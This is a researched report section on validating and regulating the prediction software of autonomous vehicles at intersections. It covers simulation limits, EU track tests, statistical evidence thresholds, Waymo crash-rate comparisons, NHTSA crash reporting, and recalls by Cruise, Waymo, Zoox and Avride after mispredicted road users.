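A model can generate realistic images without generating realistic driver behaviour. If the user specifies the oncoming car's path, the car's behaviour is only as realistic as the user's script. If the model generates the path from patterns in its training video, the problem of shared blind spots recurs and is harder to inspect. A generated motorcycle might also disappear between two frames, which would make a collision-free result meaningless. Software may not detect the disappearance, because the model need not contain a list of the objects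 that should be in the scene.

The EU assessment fits these models poorly. It requires a manufacturer to be able to repeat a random simulation exactly, which is easy if the company stores the random starting values. But it also calls for engineers to compare the software's results with exact solutions where these exist. There is no exact solution for what a street should look like, so a company would have to rely on comparison with real driving, scenario by scenario.

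### Comparing simulated and real results

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulation with track tests in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a car using Baidu's Apollo software near a crossing pedestrian, then repeated some of the safe and unsafe scenarios on a test track with a dummy. Roughly six in ten of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, while more than nine in ten of the safe ones were safe there too. This makes simulation a good way to choose what to test physically. However, the more serious error is a scenario that is safe in simulation but unsafe on the track, and even a few per cent of those would be far too many for a safety case.

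A track comparison of this kind validates the sensors, the brakes and the driving software, but not the behaviour of other people, because the testers set the dummy's movements both in the simulator and on the track. The two sets of results can match perfectly even if both misrepresent how pedestrians behave. To check simulated drivers, a company has to compare them with observations of real drivers.

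*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses paired runs differently, to make estimates from real drives more precise. The tester simulates each real drive, measures the correlation between the simulated and real results, and runs many more simulations to refine the estimate. If the correlation is ρ and simulation is plentiful, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its value without simulation. At a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 real left turns give as precise an estimate as about 5,300 would without simulation, but at 0.5 they match only about 1,330.

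The method is attractive to a regulator because the real drives anchor the estimate, so a poor simulator reduces the benefit to its owner instead of hiding the danger. However, the real drives have to be representative of the traffic that the car will meet, and there have to be enough of them to measure the correlation. This is practical for the smallest gap in each turn, but not for collisions, which may not occur at all in 1,000 real turns.

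### The developers' case

Developers argue that only simulation can test rare conflicts safely and often enough. A company cannot ask members of the public to run red lights in front of a robotaxi. In the earlier worked example, a fleet of 50 test cars needed more than eight years to meet three million oncoming cars. Three million simulated turns of 20 seconds each take about 17 hours on 1,000 computers running at normal speed. The company can also repeat them for every new version of the software, which matters because retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere, and which would be very hard to do by other means.

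Simulation is well suited to finding faults and catching a new version that drives worse than the old one, because neither use requires perfectly realistic traffic. If a retrained model starts pulling out in front of simulated cars that the old one waited for, engineers should investigate, even if real drivers would have behaved a little differently.

To claim a collision rate from simulation, a company would have to validate its simulated drivers on the behaviour that decides the outcome. For a left turn, that is mostly how often oncoming drivers fail to brake, and how late and how hard the others brake. The company could record real encounters at junctions that neither the simulated drivers nor the predictor learned from, simulate each encounter from the same starting moment, and compare the simulated behaviour with the recording. Its own car should make the turn in these recordings, because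 people may react differently to a robotaxi.

A manageable number of recordings is enough to check how often a simulator produces common behaviour. If 100 of 1,000 recorded drivers fail to brake for a car that edges out, the true share probably lies between 8% and 12%, and an authority could reject a simulator whose drivers fail to brake only 2% of the time. A sample of this size is too small to check behaviour that occurs once in a million turns. A company can still simulate such behaviour to learn whether the car would cope, but it must estimate the frequency from records of real traffic.

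## Track tests, road tests and how much evidence is enough

Physical tests put a real car at a real intersection, which removes many of the doubts about simulated sensors and drivers. But they produce far fewer turns than simulation does. An authority may watch a few dozen, and a fleet can take years to make enough turns to measure the rate of serious crashes.

### The junction tests an EU authority must see

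In the EU, approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". Annex III, Part 3 of the European Commission's 2022 regulation contains a minimum list of tests that the approval authority must conduct or witness, and simulation cannot replace them. The tests most relevant to intersections are:

| Test | Where | What it must include |
|---|---|---|
| Junction layouts | Road | T-junctions and crossroads, with and without traffic lights and with different rights of way; roundabouts |
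| Signals | Road | Going straight, turning left and turning right, under traffic lights or an officer's instructions |
| Crossings | Road | Pedestrian and cyclist crossings, with and without people on or near them |
| Right turn across a cyclist | Track | A cyclist target travelling in the same direction as the car at 15 km/h |
| People crossing the lane | Track | A pedestrian target at 5 km/h and a cyclist target at 15 km/h |

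Testers run each junction layout with no vehicle ahead, with a car and a powered two-wheeler as the other vehicle, and with and without approaching traffic. An authority that combines a left turn with an approaching car will test an unprotected left turn, although the scenario list does not include it by name. The authority can skip any scenario outside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), so a robotaxi that never uses roundabouts needs no roundabout test.

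Some of the road tests might be acceptable at a replica junction, because another clause in Part 3 lets the manufacturer and the authority choose between the real ODD and a facility that replicates it. The March 2026 amendment did not change these tests.

Part 3 sets few pass marks of its own. The authority derives pass marks from the regulation's performance requirements and traffic scenarios, which include the gap thresholds for left turns described earlier. It also chooses the combinations of speed, target type and position, which makes it harder for a company to prepare for one exact test. The manufacturer has to satisfy the authority that the car remains under safe control in untested conditions.

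Some of the criteria have no numerical threshold. The tests must confirm that the car behaves predictably, does not disrupt traffic, and shows "reasonable cooperative and anticipatory behaviour", for example when merging in dense traffic. Two inspectors could disagree about whether a long wait at a left turn meets that description. Part 3 also requires "sufficient" coverage of scenarios without specifying how many times to repeat a turn.

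### What a scripted target can reveal

On a track, testers can replace other road users with soft targets, such as a foam car or a dummy cyclist on a motorised platform. The regulation allows this if the targets have the characteristics that matter to the car's sensors. A dummy can produce a realistic lidar return and still give a prediction model very little information, because it does not glance over its shoulder, wobble, or slow down when a car starts to turn.

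In the right-turn test, the cyclist target goes straight ahead at 15 km/h, so a formula that assumes constant speed would predict its path almost perfectly. A car that passes has detected the cyclist, tracked it and given way, all of which are very important for safety. But passing does not show that a learned model predicts cyclists' movements any better than the formula does.

A better script can test whether the car relies on a misleading cue. Suppose an oncoming target switches on its left indicator and slows from 50 to 30 km/h, then turns left in half the runs and continues straight on in the other half. If the automated car pulls out before the two versions diverge, it has assumed that the target will turn, and testers can see this even in the runs where the target does turn. If the company provides the logged forecasts, testers can also check how much probability the model gave to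 "straight on" at that moment.

This kind of test can expose a specific weakness, but it cannot show how often real drivers leave an indicator on by mistake or how they respond to the automated car. Testers can program the platform to brake when the car edges forward, but the response is only as realistic as the program, as with a simulated driver.

In road tests, by contrast, the other drivers have real intentions, but the authority cannot ask a stranger to run a red light, and nothing unusual may happen all day. Testers can have a colleague play the oncoming driver in an ordinary car. This shows how a person steers and brakes, but still not what a stranger would decide to do.

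The number of runs also limits what track or road tests can show. If a car wrongly pulls out in 5% of approaches with a misleading indicator, it has a 36% chance of completing 20 such approaches without a mistake.

### The arithmetic of zero crashes

The 3/n rule used in the ISO/PAS 8800 example comes from a short calculation. Suppose an event has probability p in each trial. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

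e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 40 left turns without a crash, the formula gives an upper bound of about 7.5% on the crash rate. The true rate may be far lower, but 40 turns are too few to show that. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the traffic the car will meet, so 40 turns at one junction on a quiet morning provide less evidence than it implies.

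The same calculation gives the amount of driving needed to support a stated rate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) uses 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour as the rate for an average driver in Germany. The EU regulation's indicative criterion is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars.

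| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Driving needed with no such event |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 wrong decision in 20 approaches | 60 approaches |
| Fewer than 8 crashes per million left turns | 375,000 turns |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour | 300,000 hours |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | 30 million hours |

A test fleet of 50 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take more than 160 years to drive 30 million hours. Even 1,500 robotaxis, the most of one type that a manufacturer may register in the EU in a year, would take about five and a half years. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

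Such a trial would also fail many good systems. A system whose true death rate is half the criterion has only a 22% chance of driving 30 million hours without a death. A system would have to be about ten times safer than the criterion to have a three-in-four chance of passing.

Companies therefore cannot demonstrate the EU figure by driving before approval. They have to argue indirectly, for instance by measuring less severe crashes and estimating what share of them would kill someone. The regulation allows this, but the estimated share probably comes from crashes involving human drivers, and automated cars may crash differently.

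#### One crash in 123,560 left turns

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) gives a rare crash count for a single manoeuvre. The company reported more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns and one crash of the kind that led to the recall, in which its car mispredicted an oncoming driver. The estimated rate is about 8 such crashes per million turns, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 45.

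The top of that range is more than 200 times the bottom, so the count is consistent with almost any view of the system. The count is also probably not a fair sample, because Cruise reported it after a crash. The filing counts only "such" incidents, so the rate for all left-turn crashes could be higher.

The earlier worked example used an invented safety target of 0.1 collisions per million left turns. Even the bottom of the Cruise interval is twice that. Cruise then updated its software. To show that the new version crashed fewer than 8 times per million turns, Cruise would have needed about 375,000 turns without a crash, three times as many turns as in the original count.

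### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo has driven far enough for researchers to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, and it publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that other companies do not publish theirs, which makes it impossible to calculate their crash rates.

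Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report the full study in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to the federal regulator from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736. Many were tiny bumps that a human driver would never report, so the three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They put 22% in that category, including doubtful cases.

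Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas travelled 222 billion miles, excluding motorways. Waymo's crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Waymo's own safety data cover 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Each analysis has a category that corresponds roughly to junction crashes:

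| Source and type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues: side-on and angled crashes that people would report to police | 23 | 59 | 61% fewer |
| Waymo: crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a reported injury | 13 | 340 | 96% fewer |
| Waymo: crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 11 | 206 | 95% fewer |

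The 95% interval for the IIHS result runs from 41% to 74% fewer crashes. The two sources' estimates differ partly because they count different things. Teoh and colleagues included minor crashes and used an earlier period, and some angled crashes happen away from junctions. Waymo counted crashes that were more serious, and judging by its figures, its advantage is larger for those.

Waymo's advantage is also larger at intersections than in some other types of crash. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the human figure, at 73 against 139. This pattern fits a car that rarely pulls out in front of others but can still be hit by an inattentive driver.

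Results for people outside cars are less certain. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the 2.5 expected, but with so few crashes, the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 62% below the human rate to more than three times the human rate. Waymo's larger dataset has nine injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with 56 expected, and six involving pedestrians, compared with 81 expected. These figures cover all roads, so they do not show how many of the crashes happened at junctions.

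According to Waymo's updated totals, its cars had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). The reduction in injury crashes was 82%, the same as in March (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported a headline reduction of 95% for serious crashes.

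### Objections to the fleet figures

#### The comparison group

The average human driver is a low standard. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this point in its title, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating human crash rates does not make a fleet "safe". These studies do not test whether a fleet meets the stricter UN standard of a competent and careful driver.

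Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to measure how its cars change the present level of risk. It would also be hard to calculate a crash rate for careful drivers alone, since nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Both points are fair, but some of the evidence that the UN standard calls for is still missing. Waymo's simulated comparison with an always-attentive driver provides part of that missing evidence, with the limitations described in the previous section.

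The results also depend heavily on how the human benchmark is calculated. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, nearly six times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, and assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to police. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's approach more closely matches where its cars operate.

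Waymo's reduction in injury crashes at intersections would still be large if its human benchmark were six times too high. The expected number of crashes would fall from 340 to about 57, and the 13 that occurred would still be 77% fewer. It is therefore safer to conclude that the reduction is large than to rely on the exact figure of 96%.

The Waymo and human data also differ in other ways. Waymo has not adjusted its benchmark for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and no mileage data exist to correct for this. Waymo's cars may also take fewer difficult left turns per mile than human drivers, because the software can choose another route.

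Empty cars lower the injury figures too. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, and 81% of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer people at risk can be a real benefit, unless robotaxis add so much traffic that total crashes rise. Airbag deployments depend much less on whether anyone is in the car, and Waymo's overall reduction in crashes that deployed an airbag in any vehicle is also 82%.

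#### Rare severe crashes

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of having none. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives the number expected of human drivers as roughly 1.2, so the resulting "100% reduction" could easily be luck.

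The size of the human comparison group hardly matters once it exceeds about 100 million miles. The uncertainty comes mostly from the number of crashes in the smaller group and the size of the difference. Waymo correctly makes this point in reply to some critics, who argue that any result from the company is premature because Americans drive trillions of miles a year. Across all its cities, Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes against roughly 50 expected, a difference too large to be due to chance.

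Deaths are rarer, so a comparison is only now becoming informative. At the human rate in the IIHS study, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Driving that far takes about 18 million hours at an assumed average speed of 15 mph. Even with no deaths, that would be too few hours to demonstrate the EU's indicative figure.

#### Changing software

The fleet totals combine many software versions, and a newly retrained model has no driving record of its own. Waymo replies that its results have stayed consistent as it expanded into new areas and more complex places, such as airports. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below the human rate, close to their own 68%. This consistency is good evidence that the company's development process has usually produced safe versions.

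Waymo's crash record is much weaker evidence about the next software version. The company's total mileage grew by about 50 million miles between its June and September data updates, or nearly 4 million miles a week. At its past rate, it would expect one injury crash between vehicles at an intersection about every four weeks. If a faulty software update tripled that rate, there would be an even chance of seeing no such crash in the first week. Crash statistics can therefore confirm, long after a version's release, that it was safe, but they accumulate too slowly to catch most bad updates early.

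### A model linking failures to accidents

If test driving alone takes too long, engineers can measure how often parts of the system fail and use those rates to calculate the accident rate. Popov and colleagues, from City St George's, University of London, and Intel, built a model to do this. They argue that before mass deployment a company needs a basis for confidence in safety besides test driving, because enough test driving would cost too much and could put the public at risk.

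The model divides driving into eight states, based on whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is travelling above 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether it is braking for a hazard. The car switches between states at random, at rates the researchers estimated from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. They counted a car as braking if it decelerated by at least 2 m/s², a threshold taken from IEEE 2846.

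The simulation repeats drives of a set length, such as 1,000 hours, and counts how many end in an accident. The automated car may detect a hazard in time, notice it late or overlook it, and it may respond badly even to a hazard it has detected. An overlooked hazard can disappear by itself, for example because the car ahead speeds up again, or it can end in an accident. At high speed, an overlooked hazard lasts an average of 0.8 seconds between intersections and 1.6 seconds at an intersection before the car notices it or crashes.

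Popov and colleagues found that safety can vary considerably between driving conditions, and that some parts of the system contribute far more to it than others. An overall accident rate would not show these differences, but a company could use them to decide whether to improve its system's perception or its driving decisions first.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how counting mishandled hazards instead of crashes can shorten testing. Suppose a car meets 20 junction hazards an hour, mishandles one in 200,000, and crashes in a tenth of those cases. Its crash rate is 20 × (1/200,000) × (1/10), or 10⁻⁵ per hour. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 300,000 hours without a crash. Showing that the car mishandles fewer than one hazard in 200,000 would require it to face 600,000 hazards without mishandling any, which would take 30,000 hours. The tenfold saving comes entirely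 from assuming that nine out of ten mistakes end without a crash. That assumption is also a weak point of the ISO/PAS 8800 example.

The published model fits a left turn poorly. Its hazards come from outside the car, such as a vehicle braking ahead, but a car that turns across traffic because of a bad forecast creates the hazard itself. Severity depends on the automated car's own speed, so a car turning left at 20 km/h can have only a "minor" accident, even if an oncoming car hits its side at 60 km/h. The model also doesn't represent prediction separately, so a wrong forecast would have to count as a failure of the driving decision. A version for unprotected turns would need a state for each decision to go, the probability that a forecast made that decision wrong, and the other driver's speed.

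### Why a safe fleet does not prove a sound predictor

In the ISO/PAS 8800 example, a good enough speed check let a prediction model make a hundred times as many errors and still meet the collision limit. A fleet with that model and the check could therefore have the same collision rate as a fleet with a far better model and no check. If the first fleet's company later removed the check to shorten waiting times, its collisions would increase a hundredfold even though the model had not changed.

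Other drivers also hide prediction errors by braking. If an automated car pulls out after a wrong prediction and the oncoming driver stops in time, the error doesn't appear in crash statistics. Such errors may show up only in a city where people drive faster or leave less room.

Many crashes provide little evidence about forecasting. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes, and the researchers judged that it was clearly not the main contributor in 54. Fault can be misleading, because a car that predicts a pedestrian will step out, brakes suddenly and is hit from behind appears in the data as the victim.

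Waymo's fleet had 13 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections in 220.6 million miles, so prediction errors can have led to at most 13 such crashes, or about one per 17 million miles, under the traffic, routes and safety checks of the time. This limit matters more to a passenger than the accuracy of any one component. It doesn't show how much of the safety came from the predictor, which an engineer would need to know before changing the planner or entering a new city.

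To test the predictor itself, a company would have to compare stored forecasts with what road users then did. A large fleet could gather enough data to test one software version before the next replaces it. If a robotaxi meets one relevant oncoming car every ten miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have 400,000 such encounters a week and would reach the three million in the worked example in under eight weeks.

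## Crash reports, recalls and monitoring after release

A company with a large fleet can check within weeks whether its forecasts matched what other drivers did, but it does this in private. Outsiders usually learn that a prediction model went wrong only when a crash leads to a report, an investigation or a recall. The United States relies on reports, investigations and recalls more than the EU does because no federal authority has to approve driving software before a company uses it on public roads.

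### From self-certification to recall

The federal standards used in American self-certification cover equipment and crash protection, but not how software drives in traffic. The brake standard, for example, sets the distance in which a car must stop. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed removing the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive, while keeping the stopping distances. Covington (2026), a law firm, reports that NHTSA considers whether the software brakes at the right moment "an independent question".

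A company therefore needs no federal permission to run an ordinary car without a driver if the sensors and software it adds don't disturb the equipment the standards cover. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, does need permission to charge for rides, because its vehicle has no manual controls. In September 2025 it applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards. To grant one, NHTSA generally has to find that the vehicle would be at least as safe as one that complies. The missing controls trigger this review, so a robotaxi with a steering wheel would avoid it even if its prediction model were much worse.

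NHTSA treats an ADS, including its software, as motor vehicle equipment. Once the vehicle is on the road, the law requires the manufacturer to recall equipment with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The manufacturer can itself decide that such a defect exists, or NHTSA can investigate first.

Avride, a robotaxi developer operating in Texas, went through every step from incident reports to recall. It reported 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026. On 6 May, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 200 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes the evaluation as concerning "conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness". In June, NHTSA sent Avride a formal request for information, according to Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). On 19 August, 105 days after the investigation began, Avride recalled 223 vehicles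 because their software could make them change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance, according to the recall summary *Ads software may cause unexpected vehicle movement* (2026).

A software recall rarely requires taking the vehicle to a repair shop. Robotaxi companies usually own all their vehicles, so they have no outside owners to notify, and they often install the new software before they file the recall.

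### What companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, sets the current reporting rules. They apply to companies named in the order and to crashes on public roads in which the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

| Crash involving an ADS | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user | Five days after the company learns of it |
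| Other crashes with expected property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the following month |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |

A company must report a crash even if its vehicle touched nothing, as long as the vehicle's driving contributed, or allegedly contributed, to the crash. For example, a crash would count if an oncoming driver swerved around a turning robotaxi and hit a lamp post. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

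In May 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to continue these rules for three years. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it responded to 14 public comments, most of which supported the extension but asked for changes. The agency declined to require reports of near misses, total fleet mileage, or details such as signal timing at an intersection. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, and argued that requiring more data would add to companies' work and that it can request details when it follows up on a crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group, and others raised concerns about the order's definitions and public access to the data. NHTSA kept the definitions but said it would look at better ways of presenting the data. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

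The exclusion of near misses from crash reports matters most for prediction. In the worked example of an oncoming car, someone braked in time after nine out of ten dangerous forecasts. If that were true of a real fleet, NHTSA would receive reports of only a tenth of those forecasts. The agency also expects reports of about 5,425 ADS crashes a year, but it cannot calculate any company's crash rate without mileage data.

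In 2025, NHTSA introduced a reporting threshold for minor crashes to filter out the many cases in which someone bumps into a stationary robotaxi. This is reasonable, but it also removes evidence of some false alarms by the predictor. For example, a robotaxi might wrongly predict that a pedestrian will step into the road, brake hard and be hit from behind. If the crash causes $800 of damage and no injuries, the company does not have to report it.

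The public sees less of a crash report than the agency does, because a company may claim confidentiality for the software version, for whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and for parts of the written narrative. A wrong forecast would normally appear in the narrative. Without the software version, a researcher cannot tell whether two similar crashes involved the same model.

### Federal plans, the UN rules and California

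NHTSA has begun work on rules for driving behaviour. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for an automated driving system and assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests, according to the federal rulemaking agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office. The agenda set October 2026 for the first request for comments. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants final requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies.

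A repeatable test of an unprotected left turn would need a scripted oncoming car, so a company could be certain it had passed without knowing how often its predictor was wrong about real drivers.

In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme proposed under President Biden. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups considered a voluntary scheme too weak. The SELF DRIVE Act, one of the bills before Congress in mid-2026, would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles. In *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), NACTO, an association of city transport departments, calls for any national framework to deal with problems that cities and emergency services face.

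NHTSA also consulted the public before the United States voted for GTR 26. Its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (January 2026) asked whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with American standards and how it might affect innovation. The agency received more than 60 comments, which Covington describes as generally supportive. NHTSA would have to adopt the regulation through its own rulemaking, and after the vote it gave no specific plan for doing so.

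Adopting GTR 26 would let a company prepare much the same evidence for several markets. The main difficulty is that GTR 26 relies on a safety case, which someone has to judge. Under self-certification, nobody outside the company judges it before the vehicle goes into service, and two competent reviewers could disagree about whether its evidence on forecasts is good enough. This makes it hard to provide the certainty Morrison wants. NHTSA could require companies to keep a safety case and hand it over during an investigation, so that investigators could at least see the assumptions behind a vehicle's unsafe turn.

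Some states require permission in advance. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment, while the state's Public Utilities Commission controls paid passenger services. The department can suspend a permit immediately, as it did with Cruise in October 2023 after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices could provide a record of failures to yield that don't end in a crash, but only those that an officer sees.

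### Cruise's left turn in San Francisco

On 3 June 2022 a driverless Cruise car began an unprotected left turn in San Francisco. An oncoming car was approaching at about 40 mph, in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the road the Cruise car was entering. A safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard to prevent a front-end collision, and the Cruise car stopped partway through the turn. The oncoming car then left the right-turn lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

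Cruise told NHTSA the next day. It stopped all its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where they operated. On 6 July it installed new software, which it said improved prediction, including in similar conditions, and then gradually allowed left turns again. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed on 29 August, covered 80 vehicles and listed 100% of them as defective. Every car running the same model makes the same error, whereas a faulty batch of brake parts might affect one car in 50.

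Cruise did not accept that its car had driven badly. It pointed out that the police report named the other driver as the "party at most fault", for speeding in a turn-only lane, and argued that the software had to choose between two risks and chose the one less likely to cause a serious collision. An earlier version of the filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), states that NHTSA suggested a recall notice as the right way to inform the public, and that Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position". In describing the safety risk, though, Cruise acknowledged that the software may not have correctly predicted the sudden change of path, or reacted to it sufficiently.

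Whether braking was sensible depends on the probability that the oncoming car would turn right, which Cruise did not publish. Suppose the car could only stop or continue, and that a front-end crash would be three times as harmful as a blow to the rear side. If p is the probability of the right turn, stopping is better when 3p > 1 − p, which means p is above 25%. Suppose the model forecast 60%. If that forecast was accurate, braking was the right decision and the crash was bad luck, but if the true chance was 10%, the forecast caused the crash.

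The oncoming car's speed should have counted against predicting a right turn. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), a corner with a radius of 15 metres requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r, or about 21 m/s². Tyres on dry asphalt can provide roughly 8 or 9 m/s², so the driver would have had to slow to about 25 mph first, which takes about 17 metres when braking at 6 m/s². A right turn was still possible while the car was some way off, but it became less likely with every metre the car travelled without slowing. The filing does not give the distance or indicate whether the driver was braking.

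Cruise's account of the fix also weakens its defence. The company determined that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. The car therefore had a better option than the two in Cruise's argument, and the old software failed to find it.

### Three more wrong forecasts

Companies also identified prediction as the problem in three later recall filings. None of the crashes involved a turn at an intersection, although a car edging out of a driveway creates much the same conflict as one edging out of a side road.

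| Recall | Location | What the software got wrong | Vehicles | Crash to completed fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2022 | Intersection, left turn | Expected a speeding car in a right-turn lane to turn right | 80 | 33 days |
| Cruise, 2023 | Beside a bus stop | Expected a braking bus to keep moving | 300 | 2 days |
| Waymo, 2024 | Travel lane | Mispredicted a pickup towed backwards at an angle | 444 | 32 days |
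| Zoox, 2025 | Driveway | Expected a car edging out to continue | 270 | 9 days |

In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus that was pulling out from a stop. The software first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one, and the software treated the front section as still moving forward and pulling the rear along. The car therefore braked too late, even though the visible rear section was slowing down. This was partly a tracking error, because the software was wrong about the current position of the hidden section. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) traces the fault to a software update released on 12 January, so the fleet had driven with it for 70 days before the crash.

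Cruise limited its description of the fault to "certain rare circumstances". In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2023) wrote more broadly that the system might mispredict articulated vehicles "such as buses and tractor trailers". NHTSA's wording is more useful to other developers, who would want to test their systems' predictions for lorries as well as for buses like the one in the crash.

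The Waymo recall followed two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion, but does not give the predicted path. The most likely explanation is that the model predicted the pickup would either follow directly behind the tow truck or travel in the direction it was facing.

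The second collision shows why errors by cars with the same software are not independent. Both Waymo cars had the same weakness, whereas two human drivers might have reacted differently to that pickup. When a fleet meets one strange situation many times in a day, those encounters therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

Zoox's crash happened in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A passenger car approached slowly at a right angle, and the empty robotaxi predicted that it would keep coming. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind the car, but the car stopped to give way (Claims Journal, 2025). Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 mph. It was reasonable for the forecast to include the car continuing, since a driver edging out of a driveway may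 well do so, but the forecast was poorly calibrated. It gave that path so much probability that the planner did not prepare for the car to stop.

### Other errors that look similar

The recalls and investigations of late 2025 and 2026 mostly concern other kinds of error, including one group at intersections. On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn and stopped partly in the opposing lane. Zoox searched its fleet data and by 5 December had found 62 cases of unnecessary lane crossing at or near intersections. It recalled 332 vehicles that month, although no collisions had occurred.

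Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) gives several causes: mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes, and badly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. The last two are routing and planning errors. The first is a perception error, but it has the same effect as a wrong prediction, because software that labels a queuing car as double-parked also assumes that the car will not move, and may try to drive round it.

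Waymo's December 2025 recall involved a traffic-rule error. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars stopped for school buses but sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended. This was illegal regardless of how accurately the cars predicted where children would walk.

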